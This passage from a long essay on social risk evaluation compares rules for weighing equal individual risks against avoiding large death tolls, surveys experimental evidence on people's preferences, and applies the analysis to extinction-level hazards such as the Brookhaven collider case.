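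The planner must therefore decide whether to count the rest of the town, the country or the world before choosing a treatment for two people. The more unaffected people she counts, the closer her ranking comes to a utilitarian one, because the square root curve is nearly straight over a small range of large numbers. A separable function avoids this difficulty and also lets an agency assess a hazard without knowing how people's risks are linked, which it often cannot estimate.

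Another drawback, which Rheinberger and Treich mention, is that ex post functions of this kind can conflict with the Pareto principle. Ann and Bob would both prefer a 45 per cent chance of dying together to a prospect in which exactly one of them dies and each has a 50 per cent chance of being that person. With the square root for h, however, the prospect they prefer scores lower, at 0.78 against 1.

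The best reply is that the number of people who remain can matter. Two deaths end a community of two but not a community of 102. A defender of separability can repeat Fleurbaey's answer that the extra badness lies in knock-on harms to other people. A separable function can include harms to survivors, but none of the functions above can include descendants who are never born, because Adler and colleagues assume the population is the same in every outcome. The case for giving up separability is therefore strongest for someone who still thinks simultaneous deaths are worse after counting every harm to every person.

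Bommier and Zuber's function avoids part of this drawback. Someone whose well-being is the same whatever happens contributes a constant factor to the product, and multiplying by a constant cannot change the ranking, so the 100 unaffected people would make no difference to the choice of treatment. A similar requirement is that the well-being of the dead should not matter. Fleurbaey and Zuber (2012), in *Inequality aversion and separability in social risk evaluation*, found that within the family of criteria that includes Fleurbaey's, only utilitarianism and a special multiplicative form satisfy it.

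If ε is positive, the multiplicative function avoids catastrophes, but it also favours inequality between people whose well-being is certain. With ε = ½, giving Ann and Bob a well-being of ½ each scores 0.875, while giving one of them 1 and the other 0 scores 1. A negative ε reverses this, but the function then favours catastrophes.

It is also hard to find a value of ε that works for both small and large accidents. With ε = ½, ten deaths are 1,023 times as bad as one. With ε = 0.001, they are only about ten times as bad, which seems more reasonable, and 1,000 deaths are about 1,700 times as bad. But 10,000 deaths are then about 22 million times as bad as one, so a one-in-a-million chance of losing 10,000 people would be worse than 20 certain deaths.

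## Rules that give weight to both aims

Keeney's contradiction arises because a single function of the number of deaths has to express both risk equity and catastrophe avoidance. A planner can avoid the contradiction by giving equity its own term, but must then choose how much of one aim to give up for the other.

### Putting a price on equity

A simple rule of this kind is

loss = expected squared death toll + b × sum of squared gaps between each person's risk and the average risk.

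Squaring the toll makes large accidents count more than proportionally. The second term is zero when everyone has the same risk. The planner chooses b according to how much she values equity.

| Prospect | Expected squared toll | Sum of squared gaps | Loss | Loss if b = 0.5 | Loss if b = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opposite fates | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Independent risks | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
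| Shared fate | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Fixed victim | 1 | 0.5 | 1 + b/2 | 1.25 | 2.5 |

Opposite fates has the smallest loss for any positive b. Fixed victim has a larger loss than independent risks when b is above 1, and a larger loss than shared fate when b is above 2.

A similar turning point exists for any population. Suppose N people face independent risks pᵢ that add up to m expected deaths. The expected squared toll is m + m² − Σpᵢ², and the sum of squared gaps from the average risk is Σpᵢ² − m²/N. An equalising transfer lowers Σpᵢ², so it raises the expected squared toll and lowers the sum of squared gaps by the same amount. The planner therefore favours every such transfer if b is above 1 and opposes every one if b is below 1.

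A hazard that kills either all N people or no one, with m expected deaths, has an expected squared toll of mN. It is as bad as the certain deaths of m particular people only when b = N. In a city of a million people, a planner with b = 2 would rather give everyone an independent 1 in 10,000 risk of death than let 100 particular residents die. But b would have to exceed a million before she preferred a 1 in 10,000 chance of everyone dying to those 100 deaths. She can therefore favour equal risks in ordinary cases and still be strongly averse to catastrophes.

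The rule also determines how many extra expected deaths the planner would accept for the sake of fairness. With b = 1, choosing Ann outright (fixed victim) has a loss of 1.5. A fair lottery between Ann and Bob that has a chance ε of killing both has a loss of 1 + 3ε, so the planner prefers the lottery as long as ε is below 1/6. She would therefore accept up to a sixth of an extra expected death to give the two of them equal chances.

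Such trade-offs matter when an agency has to choose between rescue and prevention. Schelling observed in 1968 that people are much keener to save identified victims than to prevent future deaths, even when prevention would save more lives. Fleurbaey's main explanation, in *Assessing risky social decisions* (2006), is that a rescue reduces the inequality between the victims and everyone else. Suppose a trapped miner has a 0.9 risk of death, and 99 other people have independent risks of 0.01 each. A rescue would cut the miner's risk to 0.4, saving 0.5 expected deaths. Preventive measures would cut the others' risks to about 0.004 each, saving 0.6. The rule favours the rescue only if b is above about 1.57.

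### Three scores instead of two

Sarin (1983), in *Measuring Equity in Public Risk*, proposed a rule with separate scores for the death toll, equality of outcomes and equality of risks. The toll score is minus the expected squared share of the population that dies. In Sarin's example, the outcome score is highest when everyone shares the same fate and lowest when half the people die. The risk score is minus the sum of the absolute gaps between each person's risk and the average. For the four prospects, the scores are:

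| Prospect | Death toll | Equality of outcomes | Equality of risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared fate | −0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Independent risks | −0.375 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Opposite fates | −0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| Fixed victim | −0.25 | 0 | −1 |

The planner multiplies each score by a weight and adds the results. If equality of outcomes has exactly a quarter of the death toll's weight, the three prospects with equal risks tie. If it has more, shared fate comes first, and if it has less, opposite fates comes first.

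With expected deaths fixed, a larger expected squared toll improves the outcome score by four times as much as it worsens the toll score. The two effects therefore cancel when the outcome score has a quarter of the toll score's weight, whatever the population size. Above a quarter, the two scores together favour a wider spread in the death toll, and below it they penalise one. Since both scores depend on the same quantity, only equality of risks adds new information.

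Sarin's measure of equality does not always improve when risks become more equal. If three people have risks of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.1, changing the first two to 0.7 leaves the sum of absolute gaps from the average at 0.8. The sum of squared gaps falls, as it does after every equalising transfer. Sarin mentions that other measures are possible. *Ex Ante Equity in Public Risk* (1989) suggests also taking past inequality into account, which could matter to people who have lived beside a hazard for decades.

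#### Why the planner cannot average the equity score

Sarin warns against treating equality of risks as an ordinary utility and averaging it over possible results. Under the loss rule, Ann's certain death and Bob's certain death each have a loss of 1 + b/2. If a coin toss decides which of them dies, averaging these losses gives 1 + b/2 again, but the loss calculated from their actual risks, one half each, is 1. The planner must therefore calculate the equity term once, for the policy as a whole.

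The standard method of measuring someone's utility function fails for the same reason. To find out how much a planner dislikes risks of 0.6 and 0.4, an interviewer would ask her what chance of equal risks would make a gamble between equal risks and fixed victim just as good. But an 80 per cent chance of equal risks and a 20 per cent chance of fixed victim gives Ann a risk of 0.6 and Bob a risk of 0.4, so every consistent planner has to answer 80 per cent, however strongly she feels about equity.

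Keeney and Winkler nevertheless combined deaths and both kinds of equity in a single von Neumann-Morgenstern model in *Evaluating Decision Strategies for Equity of Public Risks*. They analyzed equity of the process at the level of whole decision strategies. A model like theirs can avoid Sarin's inconsistency if it assigns a strategy's equity score to every outcome of that strategy, much as in Broome's reply to Diamond.

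### Which preferences fit together

In *Equity Axioms for Public Risks*, Peter Fishburn asked which preferences a planner can hold without contradiction, whereas adding up scores commits her to a particular formula. He set out six equity axioms for two people and identified the largest compatible sets of them, first for a utility function that only has to rank prospects and then for a von Neumann-Morgenstern utility function.

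The four prospects illustrate the difference between the two kinds of function. A planner who only has to put them in order can rank opposite fates first, then independent risks, then shared fate, and fixed victim last. Expected utility rules out this ranking if Ann's death is as bad as Bob's, because in Keeney's proof the same inequality that favours independent risks over fixed victim also favours shared fate over independent risks.

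Fishburn and Straffin (1989), in *Equity Considerations in Public Risks Evaluation*, compared whole probability distributions over the sets of people who might die. Their main condition concerns a swap involving two groups of equal size, A and B, and two other groups, C and D. A little probability shifts from A dying with C to A dying with D, and the same amount shifts from B dying with D to B dying with C. This changes who dies together, but not anyone's risk or the distribution of the death toll.

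They proved that a planner with a complete, consistent and continuous ranking is indifferent to all such swaps exactly when her ranking depends only on individual risks and the death toll distribution. So anyone who uses a rule like the loss formula has to accept that who dies with whom makes no difference, but needs far less information. For 20 people, giving the probability of every possible set of victims takes 1,048,575 numbers, while giving the individual risks and the death toll distribution takes only 39.

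### Who dies with whom

In *Shared destinies and the measurement of social risk equity*, Gajdos, Weymark and Zoli (2009) think this indifference goes too far. Some people believe that death is easier to face in company, so they might want soldiers to patrol a dangerous area in groups.

The main example is a factory with five workers and four shifts. Each shift has a 1 in 8 chance of an accident that kills everyone present, and at most one accident can happen. Worker 1 always works shifts 1 and 2, worker 2 works shift 3, and worker 3 works shift 4. Workers 4 and 5 can work together on shifts 3 and 4 (rota A), 1 and 2 (rota B) or 2 and 3 (rota C).

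| Rota | Chance of dying alone | Chance of dying with two others |
|---|---|---|
| A | Worker 1: 1/4 | Workers 2 and 3: 1/8 each; workers 4 and 5: 1/4 each |
| B | Workers 2 and 3: 1/8 each | Workers 1, 4 and 5: 1/4 each |
| C | Workers 1 and 3: 1/8 each | Workers 1 and 2: 1/8 each; workers 4 and 5: 1/4 each |

Every worker has the same total risk under all three rotas. The distribution of death tolls is also the same, with a one-half chance of no deaths, a one-quarter chance of one death and a one-quarter chance of three. The rotas are therefore equally good under Fishburn and Straffin's condition. Gajdos and colleagues prefer C because it spreads the risk of dying alone more evenly than A and the risk of dying with two others more evenly than B.

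They weaken the condition to cover only swaps in which C and D are also the same size. The ranking can then depend on each person's probability of dying in a group of each possible size, which takes 381 numbers for 20 people. Alongside the scores for individual risks and the death toll, they add a third term that measures how evenly people share the risk of dying in a group of each size, with a separate weight for each size.

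If we measure unevenness by the sum of squared probabilities, with weight h₁ on dying alone and h₃ on dying in a group of three, the penalties are (4h₁ + 10h₃)/64 for A, (2h₁ + 12h₃)/64 for B and (2h₁ + 10h₃)/64 for C. Rota C always ranks first, and B ranks above A if h₁ is larger than h₃. A larger weight makes that kind of death count for more, so a strong aversion to people dying alone requires a larger h₁ in Gajdos and colleagues' formula, although they write that it implies a larger h₃.

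The extra term makes no difference for Ann and Bob. With only two people, the individual risks and the death toll distribution already determine how likely each is to die alone and how likely they are to die together.

Gajdos and colleagues take into account how many people die with someone, but not who those people are. That is reasonable if everyone is interchangeable, but as they note, it is better for a child's parents not to die together. *Dispersive Equity and Social Risk* (Fishburn and Sarin, 1991) studies how deaths fall across groups such as neighbourhoods. It distinguishes between equal risks for individuals, equal risks for groups, the dispersion of deaths over groups and the equity of the social outcome.

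Suppose Ann and Bob live in one village, and Cara and Dan in another. Under one policy, a coin toss decides which village loses both residents. Under another, a coin toss in each village decides which resident dies. Under both policies, everyone has a one-half risk of death, exactly two people die, the expected number of deaths in each village is one, and every victim dies with one other person. The policies differ only in how the deaths are spread across the villages. A planner who wants at least one person to survive in each village needs a rule that includes a term for this dispersion.

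As with the village doctors, counting knock-on harms could make a separate term unnecessary. Each new term also needs a weight, which the theory does not supply.

### Mixing ex ante and ex post criteria

Economists who study income inequality have also combined judgements made before and after the outcome is known. In the first of three prospects, Ann is certain to get a prize and Bob gets nothing. In the second, a coin toss decides which of them gets a prize. In the third, a coin toss decides whether both get one or neither does. The first two are equally good by a purely ex post criterion, and the last two by a purely ex ante criterion. Many people think each prospect is better than the one before.

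In *On the Measurement of Inequality under Uncertainty*, Ben-Porath, Gilboa and Schmeidler (1997) wanted a family of measures that could take account of both kinds of inequality. One example is the average of the expected Gini index of incomes and the Gini index of expected incomes. For two people, we can use the gap between their incomes instead of the Gini index. If the prize is worth 1, the expected gap is 1, 1 and 0 for the three prospects, and the gap in expected income is 1, 0 and 0. The averages are 1, ½ and 0, which rank the prospects as many people want.

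In *Unequal Uncertainties and Uncertain Inequalities*, Gajdos and Maurin (2004) show that any welfare function satisfying a few assumptions they consider reasonable must lie strictly between the two pure approaches. In *An inequality measure for stochastic allocations*, Chew and Sagi (2012) add a term for the correlation between people's incomes, so that their measure can favour both a shared destiny and a fair lottery over an unfair division.

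These measures combine equality of risk with equality of outcomes. Applied to deaths, the averaging rule ranks shared fate above opposite fates, whereas catastrophe avoidance requires the reverse ranking. To combine risk equity with catastrophe avoidance, the ex post part must penalise large tolls instead of unequal outcomes, as it does in the loss rule.

#### Do mixtures combine the faults of both?

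Fleurbaey objects that a mixture "adds up the drawbacks of the two combined criteria". Fleurbaey, Gajdos and Zuber (2015) explain in *Social rationality, separability, and equity under uncertainty* that such mixtures typically violate both the Pareto principle and dominance.

The loss rule has both faults. With b = 1, a lottery that kills only Ann with probability 0.45, only Bob with probability 0.45 and both with probability 0.1 has a loss of 1.3, while the certain death of Ann alone has a loss of 1.5. The rule therefore ranks the lottery higher, although every possible result of the lottery is at least as bad as Ann's death alone. Like the transformed utilitarian function with a square root, the rule also ranks opposite fates (a loss of 1) above a 45 per cent chance that both die (a loss of 1.8), although Ann and Bob would not.

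But each aim brings one of these faults by itself, so mixing them is not the source. Risk equity requires the planner to prefer opposite fates to fixed victim. This violates dominance if all that matters about an outcome is who dies. Catastrophe avoidance requires her to prefer opposite fates to shared fate. If her ranking is continuous, she will still prefer opposite fates when shared fate becomes very slightly less deadly, even though everyone would then prefer shared fate. So Fleurbaey's objection is a good reason to doubt the aims themselves, but someone who accepts both aims has already accepted both faults.

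Broome's fuller descriptions of outcomes would restore dominance. Fleurbaey and colleagues accommodate these descriptions by letting the value of an outcome depend on what could have happened instead. They find that more criteria are then possible, but that respecting people's preferences still conflicts with giving priority to the worst off if the criterion must also be separable.

The loss rule avoids one problem with non-separable rules. If two policies have the same expected deaths, adding people who are certain to live or certain to die changes both losses by the same amount, so their ranking stays the same.

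### Separate limits on individual risk and large accidents

Regulators usually limit the maximum individual risk or the maximum probable loss, as Bernard and colleagues describe, rather than choosing a number like b. Some, like FERC, limit both. In the two-person example, an agency might limit each person's risk to 1/2 and the chance of two deaths to 1/4. Fixed victim would fail because Ann's risk is too high, and shared fate because the chance of two deaths is too high. Opposite fates and independent risks would pass.

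Unlike a total score, a ceiling limits the risk to the most exposed person however much others would benefit from exceeding it. It also removes most of the inequality that the loss rule penalises. If no one's risk exceeds c, the sum of squared risks is at most c times the expected number of deaths. With 100 expected deaths in a large city, a ceiling of 1 in 1,000 keeps the sum at or below 0.1, compared with 100 when 100 particular residents are certain to die. Below the ceiling, one resident may still face a thousand times the risk of another.

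Keeney's conflict is rarely a problem for an agency that only has to stay within two limits, because a slightly more variable death toll matters only if the policy is already close to the limit on large accidents.

However, the method lacks a theoretical basis and can give inconsistent answers. Suppose an agency accepts a yearly probability of up to 1 in 10,000 for accidents that kill at least 10 people, and up to 1 in 100,000 for accidents that kill at least 100. One plant design has a 1.5 in 10,000 chance of killing 10 people, and another has a 1.5 in 100,000 chance of killing 100, so both fail. But if the agency tosses a coin to choose between them, the chance of at least 10 deaths is 0.825 in 10,000 and the chance of at least 100 is 0.75 in 100,000, so the toss passes. This verdict is incompatible with expected utility, because the value of the toss is the average of the values of two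 unacceptable designs.

The results also depend on what the agency counts as one hazard. A company whose plant exceeds the limit might split it into two sites that each meet the limit, without making anyone safer. A limit on the worst accident also covers only part of catastrophe avoidance. Rheinberger and Treich point out that someone who wants to avoid catastrophes also cares about the second-worst outcome, and so on.

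Limits also do not rank the policies that satisfy them. In the two-person example, opposite fates and independent risks both satisfy the limits, though both people can die only under independent risks. An agency could use limits to exclude the worst policies and a rule like the loss formula to choose among the rest. But it would then have to decide how many expected deaths a more equal distribution of risk is worth.

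## What people choose when the aims conflict

Theory does not settle how much weight each aim should get. Since the early 1980s, researchers have asked people to choose between more equal risks and a less variable death toll. Most chose equal risks, but they rarely had to accept a much worse toll in return.

### One certain death or a small risk for everyone

Hammerton, Jones-Lee and Abbott (1982), in *Technical Note—Equity and Public Risk*, asked 118 people whether society should sacrifice one anonymous person so that 99 others survive, or let each of the 100 face an independent 1 in 100 risk of death. Of the 118, 100 approved of the sacrifice, which is the less catastrophic option.

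Hammerton and colleagues concluded that most people are averse to catastrophe rather than inclined towards equity, at least in choices of this kind. Their findings support the aversion to catastrophe but don't rule out an inclination towards equity, because the victim was unidentified and respondents could suppose that everyone had the same chance of being the one to die.

Keller and Sarin got the opposite result in *Equity in Social Risk* (1988). Rheinberger and Treich report that 42 of 53 subjects in their version preferred the independent risks, so at most 21 per cent supported the sacrifice, compared with 85 per cent in the first study. The difference is too large to be chance, so the wording or the choice of subjects must have mattered a great deal.

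Keller and Sarin also asked their subjects to imagine being the public health officer for 100 islanders who are susceptible to a fatal disease. Without treatment, each islander has a 15 per cent chance of dying, and there are only 3,000 milligrams of serum. The officer can give everyone 30 milligrams, which cuts each person's risk to 10 per cent. The officer can instead give the 50 northerners 60 milligrams each, which cuts their risk to 5 per cent but leaves the 50 southerners at 15 per cent. The risks are independent, and expected deaths are 10 either way. All but one of the 53 subjects gave everyone the same dose.

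Rheinberger and Treich count this as evidence that people accept catastrophes, because equal doses make the death toll more variable. But the variance rises only from 8.75 to 9. With the utility function −d², expected utility falls from −108.75 to −109, a loss of about 0.2 per cent. The subjects may have disliked catastrophes and still accepted a tiny increase in variance for the sake of equal treatment, as a planner who uses the loss rule with b = 2 would.

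A lottery would have served both aims. If a coin toss decided which half of the island got the double dose, everyone would have a 10 per cent risk beforehand and the variance would stay at 8.75. Subjects could not choose a lottery, because their only options were equal doses and favouring the north.

The subjects also said which option they thought was fairer, and their answers matched their choices almost perfectly. Rheinberger and Treich infer that people chose what they found morally defensible, perhaps because they expected to feel guilt or regret otherwise. But people may instead have called an option fairer because they had chosen it.

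People do not always choose what they judge to be fair. *Chinese and Americans Agree on What Is Fair* (Bian and Keller, 1999) compares survey answers from Chinese students and junior professionals with those of Keller and Sarin's American subjects. The two groups had similar views of what was fair, but the Chinese respondents' choices were not consistent with those views. Middle-aged Chinese professionals tended to differ more from the Americans than young management students did, which Bian and Keller attribute to stronger Western influence on the young. A near-unanimous vote among 53 Americans is therefore weak evidence of what people in general would choose.

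### The four prospects with money at stake

Experiments with money can use real stakes. In *Managing social risks*, Rohde and Rohde (2015) had 55 students in Rotterdam choose how to pay ten other participants. In one version, each recipient would get either €10 or €5. The students' own payments were fixed, and in each session the researchers carried out one randomly chosen decision.

Four of the payment methods match the four prospects, with the smaller payment in place of death. A separate draw for each person gives independent risks, and one draw for the whole group gives a shared fate. Choosing half the group at random for the larger payment gives opposite fates, and choosing them by student number gives a fixed victim. The table combines three versions of each choice, with different payments and probabilities.

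| First option | Second option | Chose the first | Chose the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent risks | Fixed victim | 77% | 23% |
| Independent risks | Opposite fates | 73% | 27% |
| Opposite fates | Fixed victim | 68% | 32% |
| Shared fate | Fixed victim | 64% | 36% |
| Shared fate | Opposite fates | 61% | 39% |
| Independent risks | Shared fate | 58% | 42% |

The first row is Keeney's conflict, and people chose equal chances by a wide margin. However, they chose independent risks over opposite fates almost as often. Chances are equal under both of those options, but the group's total is uncertain only under independent risks. Much of the support for independent risks in the first row may therefore have had nothing to do with equity. The third row is a cleaner test of equity, because the same number of people receive the larger payment under both options. In 68 per cent of these choices,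 the planner preferred selecting people at random to selecting them by student number.

People preferred both independent risks and shared fate to opposite fates, the one prospect that satisfies both aims. Rohde and Rohde suggest that people may want to leave the result to nature so that they feel less responsible for it. A planner who chooses opposite fates guarantees that some people will lose, even though the planner doesn't decide who. Reluctance to feel responsible could also explain why Keller and Sarin's subjects rejected an option that made a death certain.

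Only 37 of the 55 planners followed the majority's ranking in at least two-thirds of their choices, and the preference for independent risks over a shared fate was fairly weak.

#### Equal chances and equal outcomes

In *Dictating the Risk*, Brock, Lange and Ozbay (2012) studied people who had something to lose by being fair. They recruited 152 students and gave half of them 100 tokens each to divide with a stranger. In one task, each token was a 1 per cent chance of winning a single $10 prize. Only one of the two people could win, so the outcome would be unequal however the tokens were divided. Someone who cared only about outcomes, and slightly preferred winning to losing, would have kept every token. But 33 of the 76 gave some away, and about one in six gave exactly half.

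A concern for equal chances does not fully explain the results either. The students gave the stranger less when the gift was a chance of a prize than when it was guaranteed money, although the expected payments were the same. Brock and colleagues think a combination of both kinds of fairness may describe the behaviour best. Another explanation they mention is that risk makes greed easier to hide, because a stranger who wins nothing cannot tell whether the giver was mean or the draw was unlucky.

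Feldman and López Vargas (2023), in *Disentangling Risk and Other-Regarding Preferences*, likewise found that most of their subjects sought equal chances and took more or less risk depending on how unequal the outcomes might be. These results support rules with separate terms for chances and outcomes, but not catastrophe avoidance, because a wish for equal outcomes favours everyone sharing the same fate.

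### Do people want to avoid large tolls?

Most surveys do not show catastrophe avoidance. Of the 19 results Rheinberger and Treich tabulate, 13 favour the more catastrophic option, three favour the less catastrophic one and three are mixed. Rheinberger (2010), in *Experimental Evidence Against the Paradigm of Mortality Risk Aversion*, found no aversion to large accidents among lay people or hazard experts. In a task about road accidents, Rheinberger assumed that the badness of d deaths is proportional to a power of d, and estimated the exponent at 0.84. An exponent above 1 would indicate catastrophe avoidance. With an exponent of 0.84, an accident that kills six people is only about 4.5 times as bad as one that kills one.

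A recent experiment with money supports the same conclusion. In *Catastrophic Risk Perception and the Shared Burden Effect* (Manghi and Di Cagno, 2026), 91 participants each had €20 and a 5 per cent chance of losing it all. On average, they would pay €2.21 to remove the risk if each person faced a separate draw, but only €1.92 if a single draw applied to everyone in the session. An agency that valued safety by adding up such amounts would spend about an eighth less on the shared hazard. But the participants were protecting only their own money, so they had little reason to think about the group's total loss.

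*The day after the disaster* (Liang, Rakow and colleagues, 2022) analysed a computer game in which 841 students repeatedly chose where to live. In one risky village, a disaster struck in 1 round out of 100 and hit 90 per cent of the houses. In another, disasters were ten times as frequent but hit only 9 per cent of the houses, so each house was equally safe in both. The students chose the two villages about equally often (30 and 29 per cent of choices when the damage was moderate, 23 and 25 per cent when it was severe). But they were more likely to move away after a large disaster than after a small one. People may therefore answer questions about catastrophes differently soon after one has happened than in a quiet year.

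*An experimental investigation of social risk preferences for health* reports that participants were substantially averse to risks that affect a group when they made choices about the health of two groups.

### How much the answers can show

Researchers cannot put real lives at risk, so the choices they ask people to make about deaths are hypothetical. Rheinberger and Treich add that most people are not used to thinking like a social planner, and that surveys typically ask them to ignore what their decisions would cost society. The choices in the experiments with money are real, but someone who accepts an unequal division of €5 payments may feel differently about deaths.

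Small changes in wording can reverse a majority. In a problem by Tversky and Kahneman, a disease threatens 600 people. Under one programme 400 die, and under the other there is a one-third chance that nobody dies and a two-thirds chance that all 600 do. Druckman found in 2001 that 68 per cent of subjects chose the first programme when told only about lives saved, 23 per cent when told only about deaths and 43 per cent when told about both. The possible death tolls were the same, so subjects' attitudes to death tolls cannot explain the difference. Hammerton's question, as Rheinberger and Treich describe it, is worded as the survival of 99 people in exchange for one death. That emphasis on survival may have increased support for the sacrifice, but this is conjecture.

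People's choices can also depend on whether a question refers to a time before or after the outcomes are certain. Healthcare Economist's *inequality aversion and option value* (2025) describes a health study in which people supported equality more when they judged uncertain prospects than when they judged outcomes that were already certain.

People may also judge accidents by what they think caused them, as well as by the number of deaths. In a 1995 study of the London Underground by Jones-Lee and Loomes, 67 per cent of 222 subjects thought that 25 to 30 deaths in separate accidents were worse than the same number in one accident, while 20 per cent thought the single accident was worse. Rheinberger's subjects later explained that they would hold a planner accountable for many small accidents but regarded a rare large one as a random event.

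The type of hazard matters as well. A 2006 study by Itaoka and colleagues found catastrophe avoidance in choices about nuclear power, where people feel more dread and have less control than on the roads. Most of the surveys also asked about risks to fewer than 1,000 people. Answers about ordinary road accidents are no reason to believe that Rheinberger's exponent applies to any number of deaths. If it did, losing a million people at once would be only about 110,000 times as bad as losing one.

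The risks people take for themselves may not show how averse they are to inequality in society, although Harsanyi's idea of choosing without knowing one's own identity suggests that planners could infer one from the other. In a survey reported in *Individual utilities of life satisfaction reveal inequality aversion unrelated to political alignment* (2025), 73 per cent of participants were more averse to inequality in society than to risk in their own lives, though the two attitudes were correlated. *Measuring tastes for equity and aggregate wealth behind the veil of ignorance* (2025) found that, in experiments with money, people's preferences about equity were independent of their attitudes to risk.

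#### Does a majority settle which axiom is right?

Agencies such as FERC justify extra limits on large accidents partly by saying that society is averse to such accidents. Most surveys of what people want are evidence against that claim. But surveys cannot establish whether society ought to avoid catastrophes, and incompatible axioms remain incompatible whatever the majority prefers.

Rheinberger and Treich say that who should choose the axioms is a "thorny question." They doubt that philosophers' and economists' intuitions are a good guide to collective decisions. But they think that existing policies reveal little about which axioms are desirable, that self-interest often distorts experiments, and that it is unclear how to ask lay people about technical axioms in an informative way.

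Intuitions still matter somewhat, since Diamond's objection to Harsanyi relies on one. Rohde and Rohde's planners mostly shared it when they preferred random selection to selection by student number. But a defender of State Dominance can call that preference a mistake or explain it as Broome does, and the planners' choices don't favor either explanation.

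## Harms that kill everyone or no one

A universal harm, which kills everyone or no one, fully meets Keeney's aim of sharing risk equally, because everyone has the same chance of dying. Among hazards with the same expected deaths, it is also the worst case for his aim of avoiding catastrophes.

### Three hazards with 8,000 expected deaths

Imagine that the world's 8 billion people face one of three hazards:

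| Hazard | Individual risk | Standard deviation of the toll | Expected squared toll |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal harm: everyone dies with probability one in a million | 1 in a million for everyone | About 8 million | 64 trillion |
| Independent risks: a separate one-in-a-million risk for each person | 1 in a million for everyone | About 89 | 64.008 million |
| Known group: 8,000 particular people die for certain | 1 for those 8,000, 0 for everyone else | 0 | 64 million |

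The three harms are equally bad by expected deaths. Ex ante equality ranks the known group worst and ties the other two. Equality of outcomes ranks the universal harm best, because nobody outlives anybody else. The expected number of pairs in which one person dies and the other lives is zero for the universal harm and about 64 trillion for each of the others, although independent risks produce 8,000 fewer such pairs than the known group. Ranking the harms by the expected value of a concave function of the death toll reverses this order. If utility is −d², where d is the number of deaths, the known group is best, independent risks are worse by one part in 8,000, and the universal harm is a million times worse.

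The known group is therefore the only one of the three cases that differs in risk equity. A planner who could turn the universal harm into independent risks would cut the standard deviation of the death toll from 8 million to 89 without changing anyone's chance of dying, so making a universal harm less correlated does not reduce risk equity. Avoiding catastrophe conflicts with risk equity when the only way to limit the toll is to concentrate the danger on some people.

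Suppose engineers could confine the hazard to 1 per cent of the world's population, with a 1 in 10,000 chance that all 80 million of those people would die together. Expected deaths would still be 8,000 and the standard deviation would fall to 800,000, but the people in danger would face 100 times their previous risk while everyone else faced none. If the engineers could instead divide the hazard into 100 independent ones, each with a one-in-a-million chance of killing a different 1 per cent of humanity, the standard deviation would also be 800,000, but everyone's risk would stay at one in a million. A planner who wants to limit the size of a catastrophe therefore has to give up equity only if the hazard can be confined but not divided.

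### How much depends on the exponent

A planner needs a specific function to say how much worse the universal harm is. A common choice makes the badness of d deaths proportional to dᵃ. If a harm would kill all N people, each expected death counts Nᵃ/N = Nᵃ⁻¹ times as much as a single death on its own. The table applies this to 8 billion people and compares the universal harm with the certain loss of the known group.

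| Exponent a | Weight per expected death from extinction (single death = 1) | Badness of the universal harm (known group = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.84 | 0.026 | 0.11 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.2 | 96 | 16 |
| 2 | 8 billion | 1 million |

Raising the exponent by 0.1 multiplies the weight of extinction by almost ten, but it multiplies the weight of an accident that kills ten people by only 1.26.

The figure of 0.84 is Rheinberger's estimate from choices about road accidents, and 1.2 was proposed for nuclear regulation, so neither comes from anything like extinction. According to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy* (2025), an advisory committee suggested a "small element of risk aversion" in 1980 for rare reactor accidents that cause many early deaths, to encourage the industry to make such accidents less catastrophic. The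 scheme would have counted deaths from cancer years later one for one. The committee meant it as a first step for discussion.

The two exponents give weights that differ by a factor of 1.9 at six deaths, the top of the range in the road study, and by a factor of about 3,700 at 8 billion deaths. Data on small accidents cannot support such a large extrapolation in either direction.

Surveys about larger tolls do not help much. Rheinberger and Treich list four that included tolls of 20,000 deaths or more. Three of them found that people accept catastrophes, but none went above 200 million deaths. People may also be unable to grasp such numbers. Fetherstonehaugh and colleagues found in 1997 that their subjects were largely insensitive to the number of lives saved as the number at risk grew, and called this "psychophysical numbing". If a billion deaths feel much like a million, an exponent below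 1 may reflect the limits of people's feelings more than their considered view of how bad each toll would be.

Another way to give extinction extra weight is to raise the value of each life. Rheinberger and Treich report that the legal scholar Richard Posner estimated the benefit of preventing extinction in 2100 at $336 quadrillion, by multiplying 12 billion people by $28 million each. Posner chose a high value per life to reflect the horror of extinction. His figure is 3.5 times the $8 million that the US Environmental Protection Agency was using. For 12 billion people, this increase has the same effect as an exponent of about 1.05 on the number of deaths.

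### A collider and 120 expected deaths

Some hazards cannot be confined or divided. In 1999, the public worried that a new particle collider at Brookhaven, in New York, might create a "killer strangelet", a hypothetical lump of strange matter that would absorb ordinary nuclei until it had consumed the Earth. Two groups of physicists examined the risk in response. There are good theoretical reasons to think such a disaster is impossible, but the physicists also looked at astronomical evidence, because cosmic rays have long caused similar collisions in space. One group used the observed rate of supernovae to calculate that the chance of a rapid catastrophe during the collider's ten-year run was below 2 in 100 million, and called this a safe bound.

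In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, Kent (2003) multiplied the bound by the world's population, then about 6 billion, and got 120 expected deaths. The other group's weakest bound, 1 in 100,000, gave 60,000. These are upper limits, and the true risk may well be zero, but Kent asked whether the limits alone were enough to show the experiment was safe. He thought no government would have approved a collider that was certain to kill 120 people, and he argued that a risk as high as the first bound would be at least as bad.

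The physicist who led a safety panel at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, called it "absurd" to multiply the probability of disaster by the world's population. Nobody's risk exceeded 2 in 100 million, about an American's yearly chance of dying in a shark attack. But individual risks cannot show whether a hazard would kill one person or everybody. A one-in-a-million yearly chance of extinction is 100 times lower than FERC's ceiling on individual risk for dams, but it still means 8,000 expected deaths a year.

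Kent's comparison with 120 certain deaths assumes that society's utility is a concave function of the death toll, d. If badness is proportional to dᵃ, a risk at the bound is as bad as 120 certain deaths when a is 1, about 2,300 when a is 1.2 and only about four when a is 0.84. Kent guessed that most people would accept no more than ten or so certain deaths for the sake of the experiment, so someone with the exponent from the road study might find the bound acceptable. But an agency that only counts expected deaths gets 120 without any aversion to catastrophe.

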